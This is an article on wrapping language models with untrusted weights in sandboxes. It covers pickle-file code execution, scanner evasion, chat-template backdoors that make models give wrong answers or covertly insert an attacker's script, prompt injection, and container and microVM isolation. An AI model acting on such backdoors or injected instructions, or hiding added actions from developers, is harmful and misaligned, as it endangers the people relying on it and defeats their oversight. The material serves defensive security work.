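# Sandboxes and permission wrappers for language models with untrusted weights

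## Untrusted weights and the idea of wrapping a model

A wrapper is all the software and hardware outside a language model's weights that limits what the model can execute, read, send or change, without altering the model itself. Many deployed models run inside one, but wrappers matter most for models with untrusted weights, whose behaviour the party relying on them cannot vouch for. For example, a company may have downloaded the model from a stranger, or someone may have trained a hidden trigger into it or removed its original developer's safety training. Inspecting the weights does little to resolve the uncertainty, because they are a very long list of numbers from which nobody can yet determine the model's full range of behaviour. A wrapper lets the party running the model decide in advance what the model's output is allowed to cause, whatever that output turns out to be.

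### From weights to actions

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine these probabilities. Training sets the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific body of text, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour.

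Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and a copy may pass through several hands before it reaches a user. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists people who could compromise it on the way: the original developer, a later fine-tuner, the creator of an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), someone who merges two models, or someone who quantizes the model (stores its numbers at lower precision so that it fits on cheaper hardware). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which gives a single actor more chances to introduce harmful behaviour and makes it harder to establish who was responsible.

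A model without tools can only emit text, however bad its weights are. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the bare model as a mathematical function from a token sequence to a probability distribution, with no side effects and no memory between runs. If the model outputs a command that would erase a disk, the command has no effect until a person or a program runs it.

The harness is the program that runs such commands. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) set out its working cycle as an algorithm in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. Suppose a programmer asks the system to fix a failing test. The harness combines its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes from earlier sessions and the programmer's request into a list of messages, then feeds the list to the model. The model's output may include a tool call, which is structured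 text that names a tool and its arguments. In this case, the tool is the program that runs the tests. The harness parses the call, runs the program, appends the result to the list and feeds the list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the output signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

The model can therefore affect the outside world only through the step of the cycle in which the harness executes its call. The model supplies only text, while the harness supplies the files, passwords and network connection. Matsuoka concludes that the model and harness should be analysed as one system. Even a model whose weights encode malicious intent cannot "phone home" on its own from a machine with no network, while a model without such intent can do serious damage if it is easily tricked and its harness has too many privileges.

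Matsuoka also formalizes this. The system's next action depends on the weights θ, the current input x, the environment e (tool descriptions, retrieved documents), the stored memory m and the state of the harness h. A trigger condition T(x, e, m, h) selects a malicious policy when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. A backdoor in the weights stores this switch in θ, but poisoned memory or a doctored tool description can produce the same switch while the weights stay clean. Because T depends on h, a model can behave well in a chat window and badly once somebody connects it to a particular tool, so tests in a chat interface cannot certify how the same weights will act in another harness.

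### Three adversaries and one rule

Three kinds of people might turn such a system to harm, and each has a hand on a different part of it.

The supplier of the weights controls what the model has learned. For example, a stranger might publish a coding model with a backdoor that, after a certain date, makes it send any access keys it finds to an outside server.

Someone other than the programmer may write some of the text a model reads. For example, an attacker might file a bug report with an instruction for any AI system reading it to upload the project's passwords. This attack, called prompt injection, can work even on a model with trustworthy weights, because the bug report and the programmer's request arrive in the same list of messages.

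The operator controls the machine that the model runs on. For example, a fraudster might download an open-weight model and run it at home to write phishing messages. The fraudster would then also control any wrapper that came with the model, because it is a program on the same machine.

A wrapper works only against people who do not control it. The supplier of the weights and the author of the bug report can influence only what the model outputs, so a block on outgoing connections stops them both. The fraudster controls the wrapper and can delete the block. Casper and colleagues write that users who hold the weights can trivially disable external safeguards, and that developers cannot recall copies already downloaded. They compare two OpenAI models. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI restored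 the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

Who controls the wrapper depends mainly on who has administrator access to the machine running the model. An employee who uses a model on a company server without administrator rights is a user and must work within the company's wrapper, but becomes an operator when running the same weights on a laptop at home. A cloud service that hosts an open-weight model can also impose a wrapper on its customers, but customers can download the weights and run the model without it.

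An operator needs much the same protection whether the weights or the content turned the model hostile. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers. It treats the agent as the adversary regardless of cause and assumes that the agent already has full privileges inside the sandbox. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) makes an equally strong assumption, that the model may cooperate fully with an attacker. Its trusted parts are a compiler, a code library, the runtime that executes checked programs and, optionally, a small local model for classified material. The main model, all the code it submits and everything it reads are untrusted. With this approach, nobody has to detect the backdoor or the injected sentence, but restrictions tight enough for a hostile model also limit an honest one.

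### The security principles behind wrappers

Operators of shared computers faced a similar problem half a century ago. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to program the same machine. In a report to the Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) assumed that some of these people would be malicious. The report's central idea is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. The list can be laid out as a grid with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

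Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that the attacker can alter protects nothing.
- The system must invoke it every time. If some programs are exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

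The study shows how the Honeywell 635 computer fell short. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. Treating GCOS III itself as the monitor did not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

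Many current agent harnesses state their limits in the prompt, for instance as an instruction to leave files outside the project alone. Li and colleagues find that such rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. The instruction is only text, and Pirch and colleagues note that later text can override it. Nothing compels the model to apply it before each call, and no one can exhaustively test billions of weights. Checks written in ordinary code can also fail if they guard only some of the paths. Li and colleagues tested three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command shell.

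Anderson also worried about something close to a backdoor in weights. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) describes a "trap door" that a programmer hides in an application and an accomplice later opens by typing a particular string of characters. The plan was to gather the security functions into a few modules and have only cleared people write them, in a secure environment. This is a reason to put the security in the wrapper, which can be written that way, rather than in weights that a stranger has already trained.

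Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a customer who gives data to a service that someone else wrote. Even if the customer's other files are safe, the service may fail to perform as advertised, or it may leak the data to whoever owns the service. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but bad work at least leaves evidence, while a leak usually doesn't. The confinement problem is the problem of preventing such leaks.

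Lampson's simplest solution forbids the confined program to call any other program, which is sufficient but, as Lampson conceded, quite impractical. The workable version requires anything a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. For a coding model, this covers the test runner, any package the test runner loads and any further agents the model starts. Lampson also required that a confined program keep no information from one call to the next, a condition that a harness breaks as soon as it saves notes for later sessions. Even a strict design may leave covert channels, such as variations in machine load that another program can measure. Lampson described confinement as a constraint imposed on a program while it runs, rather than a property of the program itself, so an operator can confine a model without knowing what its weights contain.

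In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* drew a set of design principles from the experience of that period. Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Complete mediation means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorised, which generalises Anderson's demand that the check always run. Complete mediation still lets a program do too much if its permissions are far too broad, and narrow permissions are of little use if some requests bypass the check.

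Their glossary also defines a capability, as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. The idea came from work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s, in which each computation carried a list of the only objects it could use and what it could do with each. AI researchers use the same word for what a model is able to do, such as writing working code or finding a software flaw. "The model lacks the capability to send email" could therefore mean that it does not know how, or that nobody has given it permission. Here, *ability* means what a model can do if nothing stops it, and *capability token* means the unforgeable permission for one kind of action on one resource. A wrapper withholds capability tokens but does not change the model's abilities.

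Each of these designs depends on a trusted computing base, the part that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training platform in which this base is a small part of the system. Groups of AI agents share a command shell with administrator rights inside a gVisor sandbox, which stands between the agents' code and the real operating system. The agents can rewrite almost any file in the sandbox, including the system libraries and the program that runs their own commands, so the designers trust nothing inside it. They trust the gVisor kernel, a separate server, and outside services such as the proxy that handles network traffic. The server holds the reference answers for grading. From outside the sandbox, it also checks for tampering by comparing the time each important file last changed with a baseline from setup. An agent can reset a file's modification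 time, but it cannot forge the separate change time because it does not control the system clock.

The trusted base includes more than software. Anderson assumed that guards and locks protected the machine and that the system correctly identified its users. Those assumptions were reasonable for an Air Force computer centre, but they fail when the adversary owns the computer.

Researchers proposed containers for advanced AI well before language models could use tools. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy followed their 2016 work on the containment problem with *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which offered advice on building sandboxes for intelligent programs of all levels. The concern then was that a system of human level or above, with goals of its own, might tamper with its tests, copy itself onto the internet or talk its developers into something dangerous. Anyone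 who downloads weights today must also consider that the people who made or handled them could be adversaries.

### A firm with a downloaded coding model

Suppose a small software firm downloads a coding model from a public website. The uploader, whose account has no history, describes it as a fine-tuned and quantized version of a well-known open-weight model. Nobody at the firm knows who trained it or on what. An engineer installs it on a company server and connects it to a harness with three tools: a shell that runs any text command it receives, read and write access to the firm's source code repository, and a connection to a package registry, a public service from which programmers download other people's code.

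This set-up is hard to supervise. According to *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for agents on Linux, a single task may install packages, run tests, fetch web pages or execute newly written code dozens of times a minute. A person cannot read every command at that rate. The firm cannot disconnect the server from the network either, because the job involves legitimate requests to registries and documentation sites. *Sandlock* also warns of the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The firm's model has all three, because it can read the source code, is exposed to text that strangers put in their packages, and has a shell with a network connection.

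The firm is the operator and wants the wrapper to contain the model. Its adversaries are whoever tampered with the weights and whoever writes text that the model will read, such as someone who hides instructions in a package's documentation. Prasakis divides the risks between two boundaries. The boundary between the sandbox and the host machine protects the firm's server from malware and file loss. The boundary between the sandbox and the network keeps the source code from leaving and protects outsiders from attacks that the model might launch from the firm's address.

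Many users have no such boundaries. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents from personal contacts, a Zurich start-up community, and online groups at one university, and treats the result as anecdotal. Still, it suggests that an engineer in a hurry could well connect the model directly to the server.

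If the firm does build a wrapper, its parts come into play in roughly this order:

1. **Loading.** Before the model produces a single token, a program has to open the downloaded file, and some file formats can run code of their own at that moment.
2. **The sandbox.** Commands from the shell, and the packages they install, run in a restricted environment apart from the rest of the server.
3. **Egress, credentials and memory.** The firm decides which addresses the sandbox can reach, which passwords and keys exist inside it and which notes survive from one session to the next.
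4. **Authorisation of tool calls.** A check outside the model allows or refuses each action, for example a change to the main branch of the repository.

Some harm can get past all four. Code the model writes goes into the firm's product, which customers run on machines with no sandbox. Anyone with administrator rights on the server can turn the wrapper off, and anyone who downloads the same weights elsewhere gets them without it. The alternative in these cases is to change the weights themselves through training, but whoever holds the weights can train them again.

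## Loading a model file without running hidden code

A model from a public site such as Hugging Face, the largest host of open-weight models, usually comes as a package. The package holds the weights, a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and a chat template, which arranges a conversation in the layout the model learned in training. Some packages add scripts or a list of other software to install. The firm's server processes all of this before the model produces its first token, and an attacker can tamper with any of it.

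| Step | What could run code | What could alter the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the weight file | Instructions in the file, or a flaw in the program that reads it | A backdoor in the weights |
| Running bundled scripts and installing listed packages | Anything in them | Changes that they make to the model or its settings |
| Reading the tokenizer and chat template | A template, if the software runs it without restrictions | A changed token table, or instructions hidden in the template |
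| Starting the inference server, which answers requests | A flaw in how it handles a request | Text or settings that the server adds |

### What hashes and signatures establish

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Changing even one byte changes the fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly make another file with the same one. If the firm's copy has the hash that the uploader posted, the firm has the uploader's file. A digital signature also identifies the key used to sign the file, since only someone with the private key could have signed those exact bytes.

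Neither a matching hash nor a valid signature shows that the model behaves well. A stranger can post a correct hash for a model with a backdoor and can sign it too. The firm also can't check the file against the original developer's hash, because quantization changes the weights, so even an honest uploader's file wouldn't match.

The firm's position is common. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to make the quantized files that most people run. About 90% of the quantized models on Hugging Face use GGUF, a format that puts weights, tokenizer and chat template in a single file. In April 2026 the site held more than 1.8 million GGUF files, which people pass on without signatures or any record of how they were made.

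Hashes are still worth recording because, once the firm has tested a package, it can refuse to load any file whose hash differs. This stops the uploader from swapping in another version later. The hashes have to cover every file in the package, including the scripts and the template.

A signature gives more assurance when the firm already trusts the signer. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* allows developers to assume that a model with verified provenance, such as one delivered by Chrome's own updater, is as safe as Chrome's other code. This works because the same company is responsible for the model and the browser, whereas the firm has no such relationship with an anonymous uploader.

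### Pickle and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others import a function by name from any library on the computer, then call it with arguments taken from the file. Pickle has these instructions because some objects need a function to rebuild them.

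An attacker can write a pickle file that calls a function to run shell commands as the file loads. The commands run with the permissions of whoever opened the file, even if the model is never run. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an outsider remote control of the machine.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first count includes many older models and relies on file extensions, but newer models seem to use pickle much less.

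Leading language model developers now also release their weights in safer formats. However, Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings. The firm's model was also fine-tuned by a stranger, so the engineer should look for such a file even if the weights are in another format.

Hugging Face created the main alternative, safetensors, because it needed a way to share weights that could not execute arbitrary code, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*. Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* sets out the layout:

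1. The first eight bytes hold a number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a plain-text data format. It lists each tensor (an array of weights) with its name, number type, shape, and start and end positions in the data.
3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

The loading program reads the header, finds the bytes for each tensor and treats them as numbers. For example, the header might describe a tensor of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256. This tensor contains 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so its start and end positions must be 8,192 bytes apart. The reference reader returns an error if the sizes disagree or the positions are invalid, as its source code on Docs.rs shows. It also rejects headers larger than 100 megabytes, which prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

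No field in this layout can name a function to call, so according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. This depends on the code that reads the file having no exploitable bugs, but that code is simple enough for people to check thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Outside specialists have audited the format. The guarantee covers only loading, so a backdoor in the weights will still be there afterward.

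An engineer who has only a pickle file can convert it to safetensors. The conversion has to load the pickle file first, which can run hidden code, so the engineer should do it in a disposable environment with no credentials and no network connection. The engineer should then delete the pickle file, since publishers often leave it beside the safetensors file and some program may still load it.

### Restricted loading and scanners

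PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, offers a restricted mode for people who still need pickle. In this mode, the loader calls only functions on a short approved list and stops with an error if the file refers to any other. The mode has been the default since PyTorch 2.6.

The restriction also blocks many legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one file the restricted mode would refuse. Some libraries turn the mode off in response. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so in its own loading function, so a user may lose the protection without choosing to.

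The restricted mode has also had flaws. *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes one that let a crafted file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the mode on. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and version 2.6 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which a crafted file could corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code that way.

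PyTorch's developers fixed the second flaw in version 2.10. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the 2.6.0 package in the Debian release "trixie" as vulnerable. An engineer who installed that package would have the fix for the first flaw but not the second. The loader is part of the trusted computing base, so its version matters as much as the setting.

A scanner examines a pickle file before anyone loads it. Most scanners read the file's instructions without running them and check the functions named there against a list. ModelScan looks for forbidden functions, Fickling flags anything outside an approved list, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two approaches. ModelTracer instead loads the file and monitors the file's behavior, so it needs an isolated machine.

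Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files. One loader was their own, PickleBall, which analyses a library's source code to work out which functions its models legitimately need. Qin and colleagues tested four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files.

| Tool | Test | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
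|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted mode | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% |

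Most of the malicious files in the 2026 test came from the 2025 collection, so the second test is not an independent check on the first. The 2026 rates also leave out any file that a tool failed to read. ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the files, and in a preliminary test ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all failed on seven malicious files with unusual packaging.

The false alarms arise because harmless and malicious files can call the same function. For instance, many image-recognition models use a standard Python function that looks up part of an object, and an attacker could use it too. Among the files that Qin and colleagues collected, 8,859 had a scan result, and Hugging Face had labelled 21 of these "unsafe" and 2,998 "caution". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Users who see many false alarms have little reason to heed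 the next warning.

DITTO reduces the false alarms by tracing how the file uses each suspicious function and passing a condensed trace to a language model, which judges whether the use is legitimate. The results depend heavily on the model. When the researchers switched to GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The trace also contains text written by the attacker, who could use it for prompt injection. DITTO withstood one such attempt in a preliminary test, but the researchers accept that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

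Scanners do worse against files built to evade them. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) made 3,000 such files and ran them through four scanners and PyTorch's restricted mode. Across all five tools, 48.5% of the checks missed the file, and the standard versions of PickleScan and ModelScan caught none. The restricted mode stopped about two-thirds of the files, and all the files it let through used an attack that works only if the victim has already installed a tampered software package.

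PickleScan's perfect detection rate in the table is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform against an attacker who tests a file on PickleScan before uploading it. The Hacker News' *Picklescan Bugs Allow Malicious PyTorch Models to Evade Scans and Execute Code* (2025) reported three critical flaws in PickleScan. A scanner's warning is worth investigating, but a clean result alone doesn't justify opening a stranger's pickle file on a server that holds source code.

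### Scripts and chat templates

A safe weight format doesn't protect against the other files in the package. Many models come with a loading script, and running it means running code from the same stranger who supplied the weights. A list of required packages can have the same effect, since the engineer may end up installing software that the attacker controls. Pradhan and colleagues found 31 such lists among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. That is only about 1%, so the firm could reasonably insist on a model that needs neither a script nor extra packages.

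Matsuoka treats malware in a model package and a backdoor in the weights as separate threats because they leave different evidence and need different remedies. A third kind of attack can use the chat template, a small program in the package, to change what the model reads.

The chat template converts the harness's list of messages into the sequence of tokens that the model reads, with markers showing where each message begins and who wrote it. In GGUF files, the template is a program written in Jinja2, a language for generating text that supports conditions and loops. The program runs every time the harness calls the model.

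Fogel and colleagues inserted a backdoor into this program. Let C(m) be the text that the clean template produces from a conversation m, and B(m) the text from the altered one. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase and a hidden instruction π. Then:

- B(m) = π followed by C(m), if the latest user message contains the trigger phrase;
- B(m) = C(m) otherwise.

The two templates give the model identical input unless the trigger phrase is present, so testing without the phrase cannot reveal the difference. When the phrase is present, the instruction appears at the start of the input, where models are trained to receive directions from whoever deployed them. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

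The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They compared clean and altered templates, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions for each combination. The trigger was a request to answer precisely, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model gave medicine instead of the priesthood as the career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him.

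In a second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger, the models included a visible address in about 90% of answers, an address hidden in a web page comment in 81%, and an encoded one in 67%. No model did so without the trigger. The researchers repeated the tests on three models in four widely used inference programs (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average.

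The effect on a coding agent is closer to the firm's situation. The researchers altered the template of CodeScout-14B, a coding model, and ran the model in OpenHands, an agent platform. When a developer asked the agent to make a web application ready for production, it did so but also added a script from the attacker's server, which it didn't mention in its explanation. They ran five trials with the trigger phrase and five without, and found nothing unusual in the files from the second five.

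On AgentDojo, a larger set of simulated agent tasks, the trigger led to the attacker's chosen action in 69% of cases for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Mistral-8B and 19% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. When the attack failed on Qwen3-8B, it was mostly because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning, not because it refused. AgentDojo's standard defence against prompt injection, which marks off material from outside sources, made no measurable difference because the hidden instruction arrived as part of the system's own instructions.

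The researchers uploaded several of the altered models to Hugging Face and removed them after the tests. The site's scanners, which check for known malware, unsafe pickle instructions and similar dangers, did not flag the altered templates. The weights in these files were unchanged, so even a perfect test for backdoors in weights would have found nothing.

Unlike weights, templates are readable, so the firm can extract the template from the GGUF file and compare it line by line with the original developer's published version. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. Many organisations change templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference warrants a closer reading but does not prove an attack. The researchers consider the comparison impractical for a site that hosts thousands of different templates, but a firm with a single model has only one to read. Many inference programs also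 accept a template from a separate file, so the firm can use the developer's version instead of the bundled one.

### Confining the inference process

An attacker can exploit ordinary bugs even with a file that contains no instructions. The parser may mishandle a malformed file, as PyTorch's loader did in the 2026 flaw. In 2024 a security researcher disclosed that llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF models, rendered chat templates without restrictions, so code hidden in a template could run on the user's machine. The developers have since fixed this. An inference server also accepts requests over a network, and a bug in handling them could let a sender take over the process.

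Chromium's guidelines treat models like other code written in languages that do not prevent memory errors, because developers usually implement models in such languages. Chrome's developers must therefore run a model in a sandbox if it processes complex data from untrusted sources, such as images or audio. Plain text that the software only splits into tokens does not count as complex data. If a website supplies the model, a trusted process must control which operations the model can reach.

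The guidelines also require developers to assume that an attacker who can influence any part of a model's input controls all of its output. Developers cannot use a model to clean up untrusted data, and they must either limit the output to simple types, such as a list of numbers, or interpret it in a sandboxed process.

Confining inference is easier than confining a coding agent's commands, because the inference process only has to read the weights, receive prompts and return tokens. It doesn't need to start other programs or contact outside servers. If the firm runs inference separately from the model's tools, it can block the inference process from doing either without disrupting the coding work.

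Llamafile packages a model and the software to run it in a single executable file. According to *Security*, a page of its documentation, the server on Linux uses a system-call filter called seccomp to restrict most of what it can do after it starts. It can answer incoming connections but cannot open new ones. By default it also cannot write or delete files or launch programs, so someone who took over the server through a bug would struggle to send data out or install anything.

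The process can still read any file that its user account can read. A further option uses Landlock, a Linux feature, to let the process read only the program itself, the folders that hold the model, and a few other files it needs to run. Because the limit applies to whole folders, the process can still read any private document stored beside the weights.

Many ordinary set-ups lack these protections. They do not exist on Windows or macOS, where llamafile logs that sandboxing is unavailable and runs without it. On Linux, llamafile skips the sandbox in its default mode, which combines a chat window and a server in one process. It also skips the sandbox whenever the model runs on a graphics processor, because the drivers need more access than the filter allows. *Security* describes that as the common case in production. The firm would probably use a graphics processor for a coding model, so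 it should check the program's log instead of assuming that the sandbox is on.

A llamafile from a stranger poses a further problem because the stranger supplied the sandbox along with the model. The documentation calls the sandboxing "self-imposed" and warns that an untrusted author could have removed it. The firm should get its inference software from a source it trusts. If it has to run someone else's executable, the documentation advises doing so inside another sandbox, such as a virtual machine. PyTorch's security policy, available as Debian's *SECURITY.md*, gives similar advice about any untrusted model.

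## Isolating the code a model runs

A model that loads safely can still write dangerous commands. Suppose the firm's coding model outputs a shell command that installs a package and runs the project's tests. The package includes an attacker's installation script, which runs automatically. The script tries to read the engineer's SSH key (a file that gives access to other machines) and send it to an outside server. It also tries to add a line to the shell's start-up file, so the attacker's code runs whenever the engineer opens a terminal.

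To do any of this, the script must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs open files, start other programs and connect to networks by sending the kernel requests known as system calls. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks only what the engineer's user account is allowed to do. The script runs under that account, so every attempt succeeds.

Reading the command beforehand gives little protection because the command looks like a routine installation. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a harness also cannot see or control what a program does after it starts. A boundary in or below the operating system covers every process in the sandbox, however it started.

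### Process rules

The lightest kind of sandbox has the host's kernel enforce extra rules on one process and any processes it starts. On Linux, it can combine seccomp and Landlock, as llamafile does. Seccomp can block whole types of system call but cannot filter by file name, because the call contains only the memory address where the name is stored. Landlock adds a list of permitted folders and network ports. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt sandbox enforces a similar policy in the kernel.

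If the rules allow the command to access only the project folder and the system's libraries, the kernel blocks the script from opening the SSH key or changing the start-up file.

Some decisions depend on details that a fixed rule cannot express, such as which server a connection will reach. *Sandlock* presents a tool that sends only the system calls needing such decisions to a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The kernel pauses the script while the supervisor checks the destination. If the supervisor only checked the address in the script's memory, the script could replace an approved address with another after the check but before the kernel used it. The supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to open the connection itself.

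The tool can also give each stage of a task different permissions. For example, one stage might read private data without a network connection, then pass its result to a second stage that has a connection but cannot open the data. These permissions limit what each stage can access but not what it writes in its result, so a compromised first stage could still pass a misleading result to the second.

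*Sandlock* reports ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions, all with the intended outcome. The checks show that the rules work as written, but not that they would withstand a determined attacker. Every permitted call still runs in the host's kernel, where a bug could give the script control of the whole machine. The paper excludes kernel flaws from its threat model and recommends a virtual machine where mutually distrustful parties run hostile code on shared hardware.

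### Containers

A container gives a group of processes its own view of the machine. Linux features called namespaces provide a separate process list, folders, network and user accounts, while control groups limit memory and processor time. The container usually starts from an image, a packaged copy of the files its programs need.

In a container, the script finds no SSH key because the engineer's home folder isn't there. It can add a line to a start-up file, but the file belongs to the container and disappears with it. Bubblewrap, which several coding agents use on Linux, restricts a single command's view of the file system in a similar way, without needing a container image.

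The host's kernel still handles the container's system calls, except those that a seccomp filter blocks, so a kernel flaw can let code escape the container. The software that sets up the container can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a 2024 flaw in runc, a program that starts containers for many agent sandboxes. Runc left open a reference to a host folder, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's files. The developers have since patched the flaw.

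### gVisor

The gVisor sandbox puts a second kernel, called Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry is an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges. When a script in the container tries to open a file, its system call goes to Sentry, which handles it and calls the host's kernel only for what it needs.

The script shares the host's kernel but cannot call it directly. An attacker would normally have to take over Sentry and then escape through the limited requests Sentry can make. NVIDIA considers this better than letting the script call the kernel directly, but potentially weaker than a full virtual machine.

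### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. The script's system calls go to the kernel inside the microVM. The host handles only lower-level operations, such as delivering a network packet or reading a block from a virtual disk, through a program called the virtual machine monitor. Amazon runs its customers' code with Firecracker, a widely used monitor.

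The script might take over the kernel inside the microVM and still find no SSH key. To reach the host, it would have to exploit a flaw in the monitor, the host kernel's virtualization support or the processor. Prasakis therefore considers microVMs stronger than containers, but does not rank them against Seatbelt because the ranking depends on the threat model.

### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. A WebAssembly program cannot make system calls and can use only the functions the runtime offers. If none of those functions opens files outside the project folder, the program has no function it can call to open an SSH key stored elsewhere.

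The agent harness IronClaw, which Pirch and colleagues examined, runs some of its tools in WebAssembly and gives them access only to the workspace. Tools it reaches through a separate tool server are not isolated this way. The WebAssembly runtime and the program share one process on the host, so a bug in the runtime, or an overly powerful function it provides, would break the isolation. WebAssembly is better suited to small, purpose-built tools than to shell commands, because the firm's package manager, test runner and everything they call would need WebAssembly versions.

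### What isolation costs

A coding agent may run dozens of commands each minute, and many of them finish in a fraction of a second. If each command gets a new sandbox, starting the sandbox can take longer than running the command. *Sandlock* compares typical start-up times. The last column shows the total delay for 40 commands.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Delay for 40 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | 0.24 seconds |
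| Firejail or bubblewrap | about 30 ms | 1.2 seconds |
| Firecracker | about 100 ms | 4 seconds |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 8 seconds |
| Docker containers without administrator rights | about 300 ms | 12 seconds |

The developers describe a test for only part of this comparison. They ran a trivial command 20 times on a six-core AMD workstation and took the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the bare command, and Docker was about 44 times slower than Sandlock. That test used Docker with administrator rights, and they describe no test for Firecracker or gVisor, so those figures are only a rough guide.

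The firm could avoid most of the delay by starting one microVM and running every command inside it, but anything one command leaves behind would still be there for the next. NVIDIA warns that long-lived sandboxes accumulate old credentials, source code and downloaded tools, which makes them more valuable to an attacker. It suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding the sandbox regularly, for instance once a week.

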